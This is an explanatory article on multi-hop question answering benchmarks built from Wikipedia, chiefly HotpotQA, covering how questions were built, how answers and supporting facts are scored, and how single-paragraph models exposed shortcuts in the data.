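# Multi-hop question answering benchmarks built from Wikipedia and what they show about compositional reasoning

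## What a multi-hop question is and how its answer is scored

Multi-hop question answering requires a system to combine two or more facts, usually from different passages, to answer one question. Researchers use it to test whether a language model can reason over several pieces of information or only match a question to a sentence that resembles it. Three widely used datasets are built from the English Wikipedia. *HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains questions that crowd workers wrote over pairs of linked paragraphs. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) contains longer questions composed from single-hop ones, and *FanOutQA* (Zhu, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) contains questions that need many full articles.

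### One question taken apart

MuSiQue includes the question "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" and splits it into two simpler ones. The answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, and the answer to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" is Hifikepunye Pohamba. Each step is a hop, which takes one fact and may produce a result that a later step needs. A bridge entity is a person, place or thing that answers one hop and that the solver needs to pose the next. Here it is Nujoma, whom the original question doesn't name.

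Trivedi and colleagues supply 20 paragraphs with every question. For a two-hop question, two of these are the gold evidence, the paragraphs that the dataset marks as necessary for the answer. In this example, one identifies Nujoma as the first president and the other names his successor. The other 18 are distractors, which do not support the right answer and make the gold paragraphs harder to find. The researchers found the distractors by running a text search on the sub-questions with the intermediate answers removed. For this question, the search would contain "first President" and "succeeded" but not "Nujoma", so it would tend to return paragraphs about other presidents and other successions. HotpotQA supplies only ten paragraphs per question, two gold and eight distractors.

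A solver can answer the question without completing both hops. Pohamba's Wikipedia article describes him as the second president of Namibia, so a solver that recognizes that the first president's successor is the second president can answer from that article alone, without identifying Nujoma as the first. This is a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer that skips one or more of the intended hops. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, found many questions with shortcuts in HotpotQA. Reasoning is connected when each hop uses the results of the hops it depends on, and disconnected when the solver treats separate pieces of evidence independently and merges the outputs. Both kinds of reasoning can produce the correct answer, "Hifikepunye Pohamba".

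The word "hop" has no settled meaning in the field. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, call it ambiguous and offer a formal definition. It requires that, among the contexts given with a question (sentences, documents or entries in a knowledge graph), some subset of more than one context together entails the answer. Each step along the ordered chain of those contexts is a hop. The condition "more than one" is meant to exclude questions that a single context can answer, but read literally it does not, because if one passage entails an answer, that passage plus any other entails it too. The Namibia question therefore passes the test, although Pohamba's article alone is enough to answer it.

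Other papers count hops differently. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) counts each distinct document the model consults as one hop, however much information the model takes from it. In *FinHopper* (2026), a benchmark of financial questions, look-ups that could be done in parallel count as one hop, and a question is multi-hop only if each step depends on the previous answer. A comparison of two entities is therefore a two-hop question in HotpotQA but a single-hop question in *FinHopper*, so hop counts from different papers are hard to compare without checking how each one defines a hop.

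### Shapes, hops and depth

The Namibia question is a chain, the most common type in HotpotQA. Yang and colleagues classified 100 questions from its development and test sets by hand and found 42 chains. Another 27 were comparison questions, which compare a property of two entities. One example is whether the rock bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. Each had three, so the answer is yes. In 15 more, the solver looks for an entity that satisfies several properties at once, such as the former Pittsburgh Pirates player nicknamed "The Cobra", who is Dave Parker.

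FanOutQA adds fan-out questions, in which the solver has to list several entities, look each one up and combine the results. For example, giving the lengths of the top five songs on Billboard's 2022 year-end chart requires the chart and then a separate article for each song.

These shapes show the difference between a question's number of hops and its depth, which writers often confuse. Trivedi and colleagues draw every question as a graph, with hops as nodes and an arrow wherever one hop relies on another's output. Depth is the number of hops on the longest path through this graph. The table counts only look-ups, not the final step of comparing or merging.

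| Question (some shortened) | Shape | Hops | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who succeeded the first President of Namibia? | Chain | 2 | 2 |
| Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members? | Comparison | 2 | 1 |
| Which former Pittsburgh Pirate had the nickname "The Cobra"? | Intersection | 2 | 1 |
| How many Germans live in the South American colony (continent found via Aruba) of Portugal (found via Prazeres)? | Two branches that join | 4 | 3 |
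| How long are the top five songs on Billboard's 2022 chart? | Fan-out | 6 | 2 |
| What is the area of the city where the partner of the *How I Met Your Mother* actor who hosted the Academy Awards went to university? | Chain | 6 | 6 |

The last two rows are both FanOutQA questions with six sub-questions. An early mistake about the actor makes every later step wrong, while a mistake about one song affects only that song's part of the answer.

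*M3-VQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, relates the two numbers by a formula in which hops equal the number of entities given at the outset, plus the length of the longest chain, minus one. For Namibia this gives 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, which is right. But the formula assumes that each later step adds only one new entity, which isn't true of questions with fan-out. The Billboard question starts from one chart and has a chain of length two, so the formula again gives two, although a solver needs six articles.

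Hop counts can badly overstate how many steps a question requires in sequence. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) classifies 43 questions of three or more hops by structure, and only 11 are sequential chains. In *SearchAtlas* (2026), all the search agents (language models that issue their own queries) searched less efficiently on questions whose conditions they had to resolve in sequence. Parallel questions can also be hard. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave the small open model Qwen3-8B questions about dates that each needed four facts, and kept only those for which tests showed the model knew all four. It failed 38.5 per cent of the sequential questions, which step forward through time, and 92.9 per cent of the parallel ones, which rank a set of events. The groups had only 13 and 14 questions, but a gap that wide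 is hard to attribute to chance.

### Three abilities in one score

Compositional reasoning, in the sense used for these benchmarks, means answering a complex question by solving its parts and using the result of one part to solve the next. Answering the Namibia question correctly requires more than this. The solver must know or find each fact, and must work out which facts the question calls for, in this case by seeing that the first president has to be identified before the successor. The solver must also combine the facts, by carrying Nujoma's name into the next step or, in other questions, by comparing two numbers or assembling a list. A benchmark score is a single figure that reflects all three abilities together.

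*Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Su, Cardie and Healey, 2025) tested 40 crowd workers separately on each part of answering questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, a related Wikipedia dataset. Participants split a question into sub-questions correctly 78.2 per cent of the time, answered single-hop questions from the supplied paragraphs 84.1 per cent of the time, and combined given sub-answers into a final answer 97.3 per cent of the time. On whole questions they scored 80.2 per cent. If a correct answer required all three abilities and they were independent, the expected score would be about 64 per cent, so people evidently can follow a plan without being able to write it out. The most common error in splitting was to leave out the last sub-question, which compares two answers, when the comparison was obvious. The study had only about six questions per task, so the figures are rough.

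With language models, a gain in one ability may be mistaken for a gain in another. Yu and colleagues compared three open models of seven or eight billion parameters that recalled single facts between 87.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time, so a test of factual knowledge would have ranked them about equal. They then tested each model on two-fact questions for which it gave every fact consistently and could answer every sub-question when asked it separately. One model failed none of 17 such questions, another failed 12 per cent of 25, and the third failed 47 per cent of 19.

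An experiment can also remove an ability from the test by doing that step for the model. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) supplies a hand-checked list of sub-questions, so any errors that follow cannot be planning errors. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) points out that pass rates for search agents are ambiguous in a different way, because an agent that gathers all the evidence but fails to combine it can have the same pass rate as one that gives up too early.

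### Closed-book, open-book, evidence-provided

How much each ability matters depends on what the solver is given with the question. Zhu and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the closed-book setting, the model has only the question and must rely on what it learned in training. A failure on Namibia might mean that it never learned who followed Nujoma. In the open-book setting, it has a search tool and must decide what to look for, find it, and notice when a result makes the next search possible. In the evidence-provided setting, it receives the documents, and the difficulty shifts to reading them and combining their information.

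Supplying the documents also reveals part of the plan. A solver who finds an article on Sam Nujoma in a short list of documents has a strong hint about the bridge entity, and distractors exist partly to weaken such hints. HotpotQA's distractor setting, which supplies ten paragraphs, is an evidence-provided test. Its full-wiki setting is closer to open-book, because the system must find its evidence in the opening paragraphs of all of Wikipedia's more than five million articles.

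### Scoring the answer

The two traditional scores come from *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier dataset of questions about single paragraphs. Exact match gives 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Before the comparison, a script such as HotpotQA's *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py* normalises both strings, which means that it drops capitals, punctuation, the articles "a", "an" and "the", and surplus spaces. F1 gives partial credit for shared words, regardless of their order. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer):

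F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model answers the Namibia question with "President Pohamba", and the reference is "Hifikepunye Pohamba". One of the answer's two words is in the reference, so precision is 1/2. One of the reference's two words is in the answer, so recall is also 1/2. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, and exact match is 0. Most people would accept this answer but not "Penehupifo Pohamba", the name of the president's wife, which also has an F1 of 0.5.

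Both scores can penalize extra words, which matters more now that models reply in sentences. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives the example of "The country is Sweden", which gets an F1 of only 0.40 against the reference "Sweden" (0.50 if the article is dropped, as in SQuAD). On a benchmark about long conversations, the same paper reports average F1 scores from 18.7 to 52.9 for one model, depending on the answering prompt. HotpotQA's short answers reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 answered one HotpotQA question correctly with just the name "Gulangyu", but with web search on, it gave the same name in a sentence and failed exact match.

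Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, measured how closely exact match and F1 agree with human judgement. Eight open models answered questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and two other datasets, and two of the researchers marked 1,288 of the answers by hand. Exact match correlated with their marks at 0.22 and F1 at 0.40. The researchers also tried language models as markers. The best, Qwen 2.5 72B, reached 0.85, though the markers did worse on some kinds of answer, including job titles. The marking method can greatly change a model's score. On HotpotQA, Mixtral 8x7B scored 7.1 per cent by exact match and 84.6 per cent by Qwen's marking. The researchers also discarded 39 of the 200 questions they had sampled for hand-marking because the reference answer was wrong, a problem that no marking method can fix.

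Researchers now commonly use another language model to mark answers, giving it the question, the reference and the answer to be judged. *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to mark HotpotQA answers, with a prompt whose verdicts agreed with people's 98 per cent of the time in an earlier study. The scores can still be noisy. In an experiment reported in *Causal Memory Policy* (2026), a marker scored the same 50 answers 20 times, at the setting meant to make its output repeatable, and the accuracy ranged from 0.30 to 0.38. It also accepted refusals as correct. *MUDDLE* (2026) uses a model's verdict, with refusals marked wrong, as its main result and also reports exact match and F1, which anyone can reproduce. Reporting both kinds of score seems sensible, because a difference of a few points between two systems on a small sample may come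 from the marker.

Answers to fan-out questions are lists, so each item needs a score. Zhu and colleagues compute a loose accuracy, the share of reference strings that appear somewhere in the response, and a strict accuracy, which is 1 only if all of them appear. A response with four of five reference strings gets a loose accuracy of 0.8 and a strict accuracy of 0. Neither measure penalises wrong items, so a model can pad its list without losing marks. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this lean towards recall, and therefore also use GPT-4 as a grader. Another method is to mark each item in the model's answer as right or wrong and compute precision as well. In *ListQA* (2026), a language model that marked items this way agreed with human graders on 92.8 per cent of 3,313 items.

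### Why Wikipedia

Before HotpotQA, the main way to get multi-hop questions in bulk was to generate them from a knowledge base, a database of facts in the form subject, relation, object. WikiHop (2018) was generated this way from Wikidata, and ComplexWebQuestions (2018) also started from a knowledge base. The HotpotQA paper argues that the database's fixed list of relations limits what such questions can be about. Knowledge bases are also incomplete, so a question may appear to need two steps because the database has no direct link between two entities, even though an article states that link in a single sentence.

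Wikipedia's text offers some of the same structure with fewer of these limits. Most articles concern one entity, and a hyperlink in an opening paragraph usually marks a real relation that an editor has identified between that entity and another, so two linked articles are promising material for a two-hop question. Links also help with checking, and Zhu and colleagues used them to examine articles that connect to all of a question's evidence. The licence lets researchers redistribute the text, and they can freeze a copy of the whole encyclopedia. For example, the reference answer to a FanOutQA question about the ages of the five most followed people on Instagram gives Cristiano Ronaldo's age as 38, which was correct on 20 November 2023, the date of the dataset's snapshot.

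## HotpotQA: questions written over pairs of linked paragraphs

Yang and colleagues wanted more than a hundred thousand multi-hop questions in ordinary language. In pilot studies, they gave crowd workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs, but for most sets the workers struggled to come up with a sensible question that required every paragraph. The researchers therefore wrote a program to choose the paragraphs, and the workers wrote the questions.

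### Choosing the paragraphs

The researchers started with a copy of the English Wikipedia from 1 October 2017. They built a graph of its articles, with an arrow from article A to article B if A's first paragraph links to B. They later posted a correction to the paper on the HotpotQA website, saying that "first paragraph" meant the first one with more than 50 characters of plain text. Each link can be the basis for a question. If the article on the band Radiohead links to the one on Thom Yorke, a worker can ask when the band's singer and songwriter was born, and Yorke is the bridge entity.

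Most links are less helpful. All kinds of articles link to countries they have little in common with, and few crowd workers can think of a good question about the internet protocol IPv4. The researchers therefore restricted article B to a hand-picked set of pages. They took 591 categories from lists of popular pages compiled by WikiProjects (groups of editors who each look after one subject), sampled pairs from each category, and kept the categories in which a pair was likely to allow a multi-hop question. The program then picked one of these bridge pages at random, followed by one of the links pointing to it, so a page with thousands of incoming links was no more likely to be chosen than a page with five.

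A quarter of the time, the program instead set up a comparison question, which did not use links. The researchers had compiled 42 lists of similar entities from Wikipedia, such as the highest mountains on Earth, and the program drew two entries from one list. For half of these pairs, the worker had to write a yes/no question, because such questions can require both articles. Someone who reads only the article on Iron Maiden can say whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC is the British band, but needs both articles to say whether the two bands come from the same country.

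The other half of the comparison questions kept the weaker form, and some of them can be answered from one paragraph, which the yes/no form was meant to prevent. *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering* (Asai et al., 2019) cites a question about which of two films, *The Bears and I* and *Oceans*, came out on 31 July 1974. The paragraph on *The Bears and I* gives that date, so a solver can ignore the paragraph on *Oceans*.

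### Writing the questions

Workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk read the two paragraphs and wrote a question that was supposed to need both. They had to use complete names so that the question would make sense to someone who hadn't seen the paragraphs. They also gave the answer and marked the sentences that determine it, called supporting facts.

One example pairs the paragraph on *Return to Olympus*, the only album by the band Malfunkshun, with the paragraph on Mother Love Bone. The question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of *Apple*. The Mother Love Bone paragraph identifies him as frontman Andrew Wood, and the album's paragraph names Wood as Malfunkshun's lead singer. The worker marked five of the eight sentences as supporting facts. The link between the paragraphs only paired them. It leads to Mother Love Bone, which the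 question names, while the bridge entity a solver has to identify is Wood.

The workers' bonuses may have affected the questions. One scheme rewarded the workers who had written the most at every 200 questions, and the other based the bonus on the number of questions written per hour. Yang and colleagues describe the bonuses as an incentive for better data and faster work, but both schemes pay for volume, and a question that needs only one paragraph is probably quicker to write. The most productive workers wrote more than 70 per cent of the data.

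### Sorting by difficulty

Some workers had been writing single-hop questions, so the researchers read roughly three to ten questions from each of the top contributors. If an overwhelming share of a worker's sample needed only one paragraph, they moved all of that worker's questions into a set called *train-easy*, which has 18,089 questions. This filter was coarse, because a worker who wrote single-hop questions half the time presumably passed, and the researchers did not check less productive workers this way.

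The researchers used a trained model to filter the remaining 94,690 questions. They applied three-fold cross-validation, training on two thirds of the data and testing on the other third in rotation, so that each question was answered by a model that had not trained on it. The models answered 60 per cent correctly and with high confidence, and these 56,814 questions became *train-medium*. Another 15,661 became *train-hard*. The rest formed a development set and two test sets, one for each setting of the benchmark, with 7,405 questions each. The full dataset has 112,779 questions.

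The evaluation questions are those that a 2018 model got wrong or was unsure about, and they do not necessarily need more reasoning. When the researchers checked samples by hand, 93.3 per cent of the medium questions were multi-hop, against 92.0 per cent in the development set. The samples differed more in the type of question. Questions that require finding one entity with several properties made up 32 per cent of the medium sample and 15 per cent of the development sample. The filter had removed many questions of a kind that one architecture was good at, so a model with other strengths may not find the "hard" questions especially hard.

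### The kinds of question

The researchers classified 100 questions from the development and test sets and another 100 from *train-medium* and *train-hard* combined. The table gives both sets of results as percentages, with some examples shortened.

| What the question requires | Example | Development and test | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a bridge entity, then a fact about it | Which team does the MVP of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic play for? | 42 | 38 |
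| Comparing two entities | Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members? | 27 | 20 |
| Finding an entity with several properties | Which former Pittsburgh Pirate had the nickname "The Cobra"? | 15 | 29 |
| Inferring a property through a bridge entity | In which city is Marine Air Control Group 28? | 6 | 2 |
| Other, with more than two supporting facts | Which other towns merged into the ward that gave Yodobashi Camera its name? | 2 | 7 |
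| One paragraph only | | 6 | 2 |
| Unanswerable | | 2 | 2 |

Answering the basketball question takes two steps. One paragraph names Buddy Hield as the tournament's most valuable player, and the other describes him as a player for the Sacramento Kings. Hield has changed teams since 2017, so a model that correctly gives his current team is marked wrong.

A sample of 100 questions gives only rough shares. The hand analysis puts comparison questions at 27 per cent, but Asai and colleagues, using the labels for the whole development set, count 1,487 out of 7,405, or 20 per cent. The other 5,918 are labelled "bridge". That label records how the program chose the paragraphs, and it covers every row of the table except comparisons, including the question about "The Cobra". The figure of 6 per cent for questions that need only one paragraph is the most doubtful in the table, because later tests found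 far more such questions.

### Two settings and the scores of 2018

In the distractor setting, the eight distractors come from a search that uses the question as its query and ranks paragraphs by tf-idf, a measure of shared words and word pairs that gives more weight to rare ones. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) found that some distractors contain enough relevant information for a model to reach a consistent answer without all of the gold evidence. It also found a question for which the gold paragraphs support a second valid answer, "actor".

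Researchers still use both the ten-paragraph setting and the full-wiki one, in which the system has to find the paragraphs itself. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026), for instance, tests an agent with the ten paragraphs and again with a search index over the full collection.

Yang and colleagues' baseline was a then-standard type of reading model, a recurrent neural network with attention layers that relate the words of the paragraphs to the question and to one another. An added component classified the answer as "yes", "no" or a stretch of text. In the full-wiki setting, a word-overlap search cut the collection to at most 5,000 paragraphs and then to ten, which the same model read. The model's scores on the development set were as follows.

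| Questions | Distractor, exact match | Distractor, F1 | Full wiki, exact match | Full wiki, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44.4 | 58.3 | 24.7 | 34.4 |
| Bridge | 43.4 | 59.1 | 19.8 | 30.4 |
| Comparison | 48.6 | 55.1 | 43.9 | 50.7 |

F1 rose from 58.3 to 63.6 when the model received only the two gold paragraphs, and to 67.0 when it received only the supporting sentences. Its errors therefore came partly from failing to find the right text among ten paragraphs, but mostly from failing to extract the answer from that text.

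To measure human performance, the researchers had at least three more workers answer each of 1,000 questions, then scored the question writers' original answers against theirs. The writers reached 83.6 exact match and 91.4 F1. On the same questions, the baseline reached 69.0 F1 with distractors, about 22 points lower. Comparing the writers' F1 with the baseline's 58.3 would overstate the gap. The baseline most likely scored higher on these 1,000 questions because an answer could match any of several references.

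Current models have closed most of the gap. *RAG-Stress* (2026) reports HotpotQA accuracy of 84.7 to 89.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 and 87.6 to 90.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, across six variants of its test. The set-up differs from that of 2018, so the comparison is loose, but models have clearly improved. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), the much smaller Qwen3-8B answered 631 of 1,000 distractor-setting questions correctly at the first attempt. The paper suggests that the dataset may therefore be saturated, though 63 per cent is some way short of that. Still, the "hard" label now means little if a small open model can answer most of a set of questions chosen because an earlier model failed them.

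### Scoring the supporting facts

HotpotQA also asks systems to name the supporting sentences, and it scores both these and the answers by exact match and F1. To calculate joint F1, it multiplies answer precision by supporting-fact precision, does the same for recall, and takes the harmonic mean of the two products. The 2018 baseline had a joint F1 of 40.9 in the distractor setting and 17.7 in the full-wiki setting. People sometimes disagree about which sentences count as support. The question writers' choices had an F1 of 90.0 but matched another worker's exactly only 61.5 per cent of the time.

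A good joint score doesn't guarantee that the sentences explain the answer. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) gives an example in which a model answers correctly and names two sentences, one a real supporting fact and the other irrelevant. The answer has an F1 of 1 and the facts have 0.5, so the joint score is 0.5. But neither sentence contains the answer, so a reader couldn't use them to check it. When Schuff and colleagues ran a leading 2019 model on the development set, 11.6 per cent of its answers lay outside the sentences it had marked as relevant. The scores also penalise a model that gives a wrong answer together with the sentences that misled it, although those sentences would help a user spot the mistake.

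*XHotpotQA* (2026), a project to translate HotpotQA, traced two faults to the original hard training and development sets, which have 23,066 questions. In those sets, 137 records contain a blank sentence, and five have a supporting-fact label that points to a sentence that doesn't exist. Faults this rare hardly affect an average score.

### Why bridge questions suffer without the paragraphs

Between the two settings, F1 fell from 59 to 30 on bridge questions but only from 55 to 51 on comparison questions. The same model read the paragraphs in both settings, so the difference must come from which paragraphs it received. A comparison question names both entities, so a search for its words tends to find both articles, while a bridge question usually names only one.

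Qi, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation*, show why a single search often misses one of the two gold paragraphs. Their example asks which novel by the author of *Armada* Steven Spielberg would turn into a film. A search easily finds the article on *Armada*, but the other gold paragraph is about the author, Ernest Cline, whose name is not in the question, and many other paragraphs share more words with the question. On the development set, a single search over 5,233,329 paragraphs put the easier gold paragraph in its top ten results for 87.9 per cent of questions and the harder one for 36.9 per cent. Excluding comparison questions, the second figure was 27.9 per cent. Their system picks a new query from the first results (here, "Ernest Cline") and searches again, which raised the 27.9 per cent to 53.2.

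The drop for bridge questions is therefore mainly a failure of search, but the search itself requires connected reasoning in the sense used here, because the second search depends on the result of the first. A single search skips this step, and a system given ten paragraphs including Cline's no longer has to take it. The full-wiki setting is therefore the stricter test of whether a system carries a result from one hop to the next.

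It also has a weakness, because the links that the program used to pair the paragraphs can lead a search system back to them. Asai and colleagues found both gold paragraphs among the top 20 results of a word-overlap search for 35.1 per cent of questions. Adding every paragraph linked from those 20 raised the figure to 75.4 per cent, and starting from 500 results raised it to 89.2 per cent. A system that follows links can therefore collect the evidence without working out who wrote *Armada*, though it still has to choose among many paragraphs. Their system chose well enough to score 57.8 by exact match on bridge questions and 70.5 on comparison questions, up from the baseline's 19.8 and 43.9 a year earlier. Document collections without such links don't offer this help.

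### 2WikiMultihopQA: questions from templates and rules

Two years after HotpotQA, *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) introduced 2WikiMultihopQA, a dataset built without crowd workers. It combines the summaries of Wikipedia articles with facts from Wikidata, the knowledge base that accompanies Wikipedia, and uses templates to turn the facts into questions of four types.

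Comparison questions resemble HotpotQA's, such as who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln. Compositional questions chain two facts, for example by asking for the founder of the company that distributed the film *La La Land*. Inference questions also chain two facts, but a logical rule combines them into one everyday relation. For example, Wikidata records Lincoln's mother and her father, and one of the dataset's 28 rules defines a mother's father as a maternal grandfather, so the template can generate a question about Lincoln's maternal grandfather. Bridge-comparison questions combine a chain with a comparison, such as which of two films has the director who was born first, and require four paragraphs instead of two.

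2WikiMultihopQA has 192,606 questions, with 12,576 each in the development and test sets. Its main advantage over HotpotQA is that every question comes with the Wikidata facts that lead from the question to the answer. HotpotQA marks the supporting sentences but not the order in which a solver should find them. Researchers can reuse the Wikidata facts for other purposes. In *CONRAG*, Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues (2026) took the 6,785 compositional and inference questions in the development set, gave their system the starting entity and the answer, and asked for the bridge entity between them.

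Questions written from templates are less varied because a template fixes both the wording and the kind of reasoning. A model trained on many questions of one type may therefore learn the pattern rather than the skill. The method also depends on both Wikipedia text and Wikidata facts, which did not match in 8 of 100 sampled questions. HotpotQA's questions can't have this mismatch because workers wrote them from the text itself, though they have other faults.

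### What the construction fixes in advance

HotpotQA's design limits what it can measure, because every question comes from two documents and a system can rely on that. Qi and colleagues programmed their system to search exactly twice and left deciding when to stop for later work. A researcher with a question rarely knows in advance how many documents they will need, and a system that always stops at two has not learned to recognize when it needs more information.

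The documents are also short. Workers saw only the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which state the main facts about a subject, so no question requires a system to read a long article, find a detail in the middle of one, or relate one part of an article to another. Separate tests are needed to measure how scores change when documents are longer or more numerous.

Answers are short because, apart from "yes" and "no", they are stretches of text from a paragraph. *Self-prompted Chain-of-Thought on Large Language Models for Open-domain Multi-hop Reasoning* (2023) reports an average answer length of 2.46 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the development set, compared with 2.41 for 2WikiMultihopQA. In a sample of 100 HotpotQA answers, 30 were people, 13 were groups or organisations and 10 were places. A solver may have to count or subtract, as with the members of LostAlone and Guster,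 but the result can be the answer only if a paragraph states it. The format doesn't allow answers that list items from several articles or explain why two facts belong together.

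## Tests that withhold part of the evidence

Yang and colleagues judged by hand that 6 per cent of HotpotQA's evaluation questions needed only one paragraph. In 2019 and 2020, several groups checked this by experiment. Some built models that could not combine paragraphs. Such a model should do no better than guessing on questions that need two paragraphs, so a high score means that many questions have shortcuts. Others deleted a gold paragraph from the model's input and measured how much of the score remained.

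### A model that reads one paragraph at a time

Min and colleagues built their model from BERT, Google's 2018 language model. BERT received the question with one of the ten paragraphs and scored the possibilities that the answer was a stretch of that paragraph, "yes", "no", or missing. They repeated this for every paragraph and kept the answer from the paragraph with the lowest "missing" score. Because the model read each paragraph separately, it couldn't find a bridge entity in one and look it up in another.

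This single-paragraph model scored 67.08 F1 on the development set. The 2018 baseline, which read all ten paragraphs together, had scored 58.3. The best multi-hop systems on the public leaderboard in March 2019 scored between 68 and 70 on the hidden test set. The single-paragraph model was less than three points behind them, even though it could not combine information across paragraphs, the skill the benchmark was supposed to measure.

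The model didn't need much of the question either. Min and colleagues cut every question to five words, starting from the question word, so that one about an actress's career became "What government position was held". F1 fell only to 52.13. The remaining words mostly indicate what type of thing the answer is, and that was often enough to find it among ten short paragraphs.

Some of this skill probably came from training on HotpotQA itself. Malon and Bai (2020), in *Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering*, tested a BERT reader trained only on single-paragraph questions from SQuAD. They gave it 3,214 of HotpotQA's bridge questions, each with only the paragraph that contains the answer. It scored 34.9 F1, about half what Min and colleagues' model scored with eight distractor paragraphs included. The comparison is loose because the questions were a selected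 subset and the SQuAD reader had learned to leave a question unanswered when the paragraph didn't seem to fit it.

### Why one paragraph was enough

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. The reader is meant to find bonobos mentioned in the paragraph on the reserve, then find the former name, "pygmy chimpanzee", in the paragraph on the bonobo. Only one of the ten paragraphs supplied is about an animal. The distractors describe other protected areas, a French commune and some small islands. Most of the question's distinctive words come from the reserve's name, so HotpotQA's word-overlap search returned more reserves and no animals. A reader can therefore answer without the paragraph on the reserve by looking for an animal with a former name.

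People can also answer many multi-hop questions with part of the evidence missing. Min and colleagues gave graduate students in language processing 200 bridge questions, each with the eight distractors and the gold paragraph containing the answer, but not the other gold paragraph. The students scored 82.06 F1. Another group answered the same questions with all ten paragraphs and scored 87.37, only about five points higher.

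The researchers then sorted 100 bridge questions by what a reader needs in order to answer them. The examples in the table are reworded.

| What the reader needs | Example | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Several hops | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? | 27 |
| One hop, because the distractors are weak | Which government post did the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* hold? | 35 |
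| One hop, because part of the question is redundant | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? | 26 |
| One hop, because the question is simple | When did Poison release *Shut Up, Make Love*? | 8 |
| (Wrong or ambiguous reference answer) | | 4 |

The Hefferline question needs both hops because the distractor paragraphs include several universities. The actress question can be answered with one hop because only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government post. Kaiser Ventures had only one founder, so a reader can answer that question without the clause about shipbuilding, whatever the other paragraphs contain.

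Better distractors could remove the shortcut from the 35 per cent and make them real multi-hop questions, but would not help with the 34 per cent that have redundant or simple wording. The figure of 27 per cent may overstate how many questions need multi-hop reasoning, since a model can sometimes guess correctly between two or three universities. It also comes from a sample of only 100 questions, all of them bridge questions.

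Comparison questions were harder to answer from a single paragraph. Min and colleagues used rules to sort them into groups. For 45 per cent, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, the reader always needs both paragraphs. For another 36 per cent, it depends on the facts. For example, if *Hot Rod* were not a magazine, its paragraph alone would settle whether *Hot Rod* and *The Memory of Our People* are both magazines. The single-paragraph model scored 54.46 and 56.16 F1 on these two groups, close to chance for a choice between two options. It scored 70.54 on the 17 per cent that one paragraph can always settle. The shortcuts were so concentrated in the bridge questions, which were designed as chains.

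### Harder distractors, and all of Wikipedia

Since weak distractors were the largest single cause, Min and colleagues tried to find stronger ones. For each question, they took the 50 paragraphs that the usual word-overlap search ranked highest, ran the single-paragraph model on all of them, and kept the eight it rated most likely to contain the answer. Fewer than one in ten of these had been among the original distractors. With these distractors, the model's F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84. When the distractors also had to match the gold paragraphs in type (a person for a person, for example), F1 fell to 40.73.

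The new distractors fooled the original model but did not force multi-hop reasoning, because they left cues that a single-paragraph model could learn. The researchers chose distractors for the training questions in the same way and retrained the model, which still read one paragraph at a time. Its F1 on the harder set rose to 60.10, or 58.42 with type-matched distractors. On the original distractors, the retrained model scored 59.12, eight points below the original model, so it had probably learned different cues rather than more of them. The researchers had chosen the new distractors to fool the original model, and a fresh set aimed at the retrained one might have lowered its score again.

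The model did much worse in the full-wiki setting, where it scored about 38 F1 and the best system on the leaderboard scored 48.87. The main cause was again the search, which missed the bonobo paragraph for the same reason that a single search misses Ernest Cline's in the *Armada* example. Retrieving 500 paragraphs instead of 10 raised F1 by less than a point, to 39.12.

Adding the gold paragraphs to the 500 retrieved ones raised the single-paragraph model's F1 score to 53.12. Hundreds of distractors made shortcuts harder to use, but the model still earned more than half of the available points. Its low full-wiki score therefore came from both missing paragraphs and less usable shortcuts, and better retrieval would raise it without changing how the model reasons.

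### Similar results from other designs

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, independently reached a similar conclusion under a stricter limit. Their models scored each sentence separately against the question and only had to pick one that contains the answer. The better of two such models did so for 57.2 per cent of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4 per cent for random choice. On SQuAD, whose questions rarely need more than one sentence, it succeeded for 88.0 per cent.

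One of their examples asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The question is meant to require identifying The Oberoi Group first, but the sentence that places the company's head office in Delhi shares so many words with the question that a model can pick it without learning how the family and the company are related. Picking a sentence is easier than extracting the answer from it, so the 57.2 per cent figure somewhat overstates how many questions such a model could answer.

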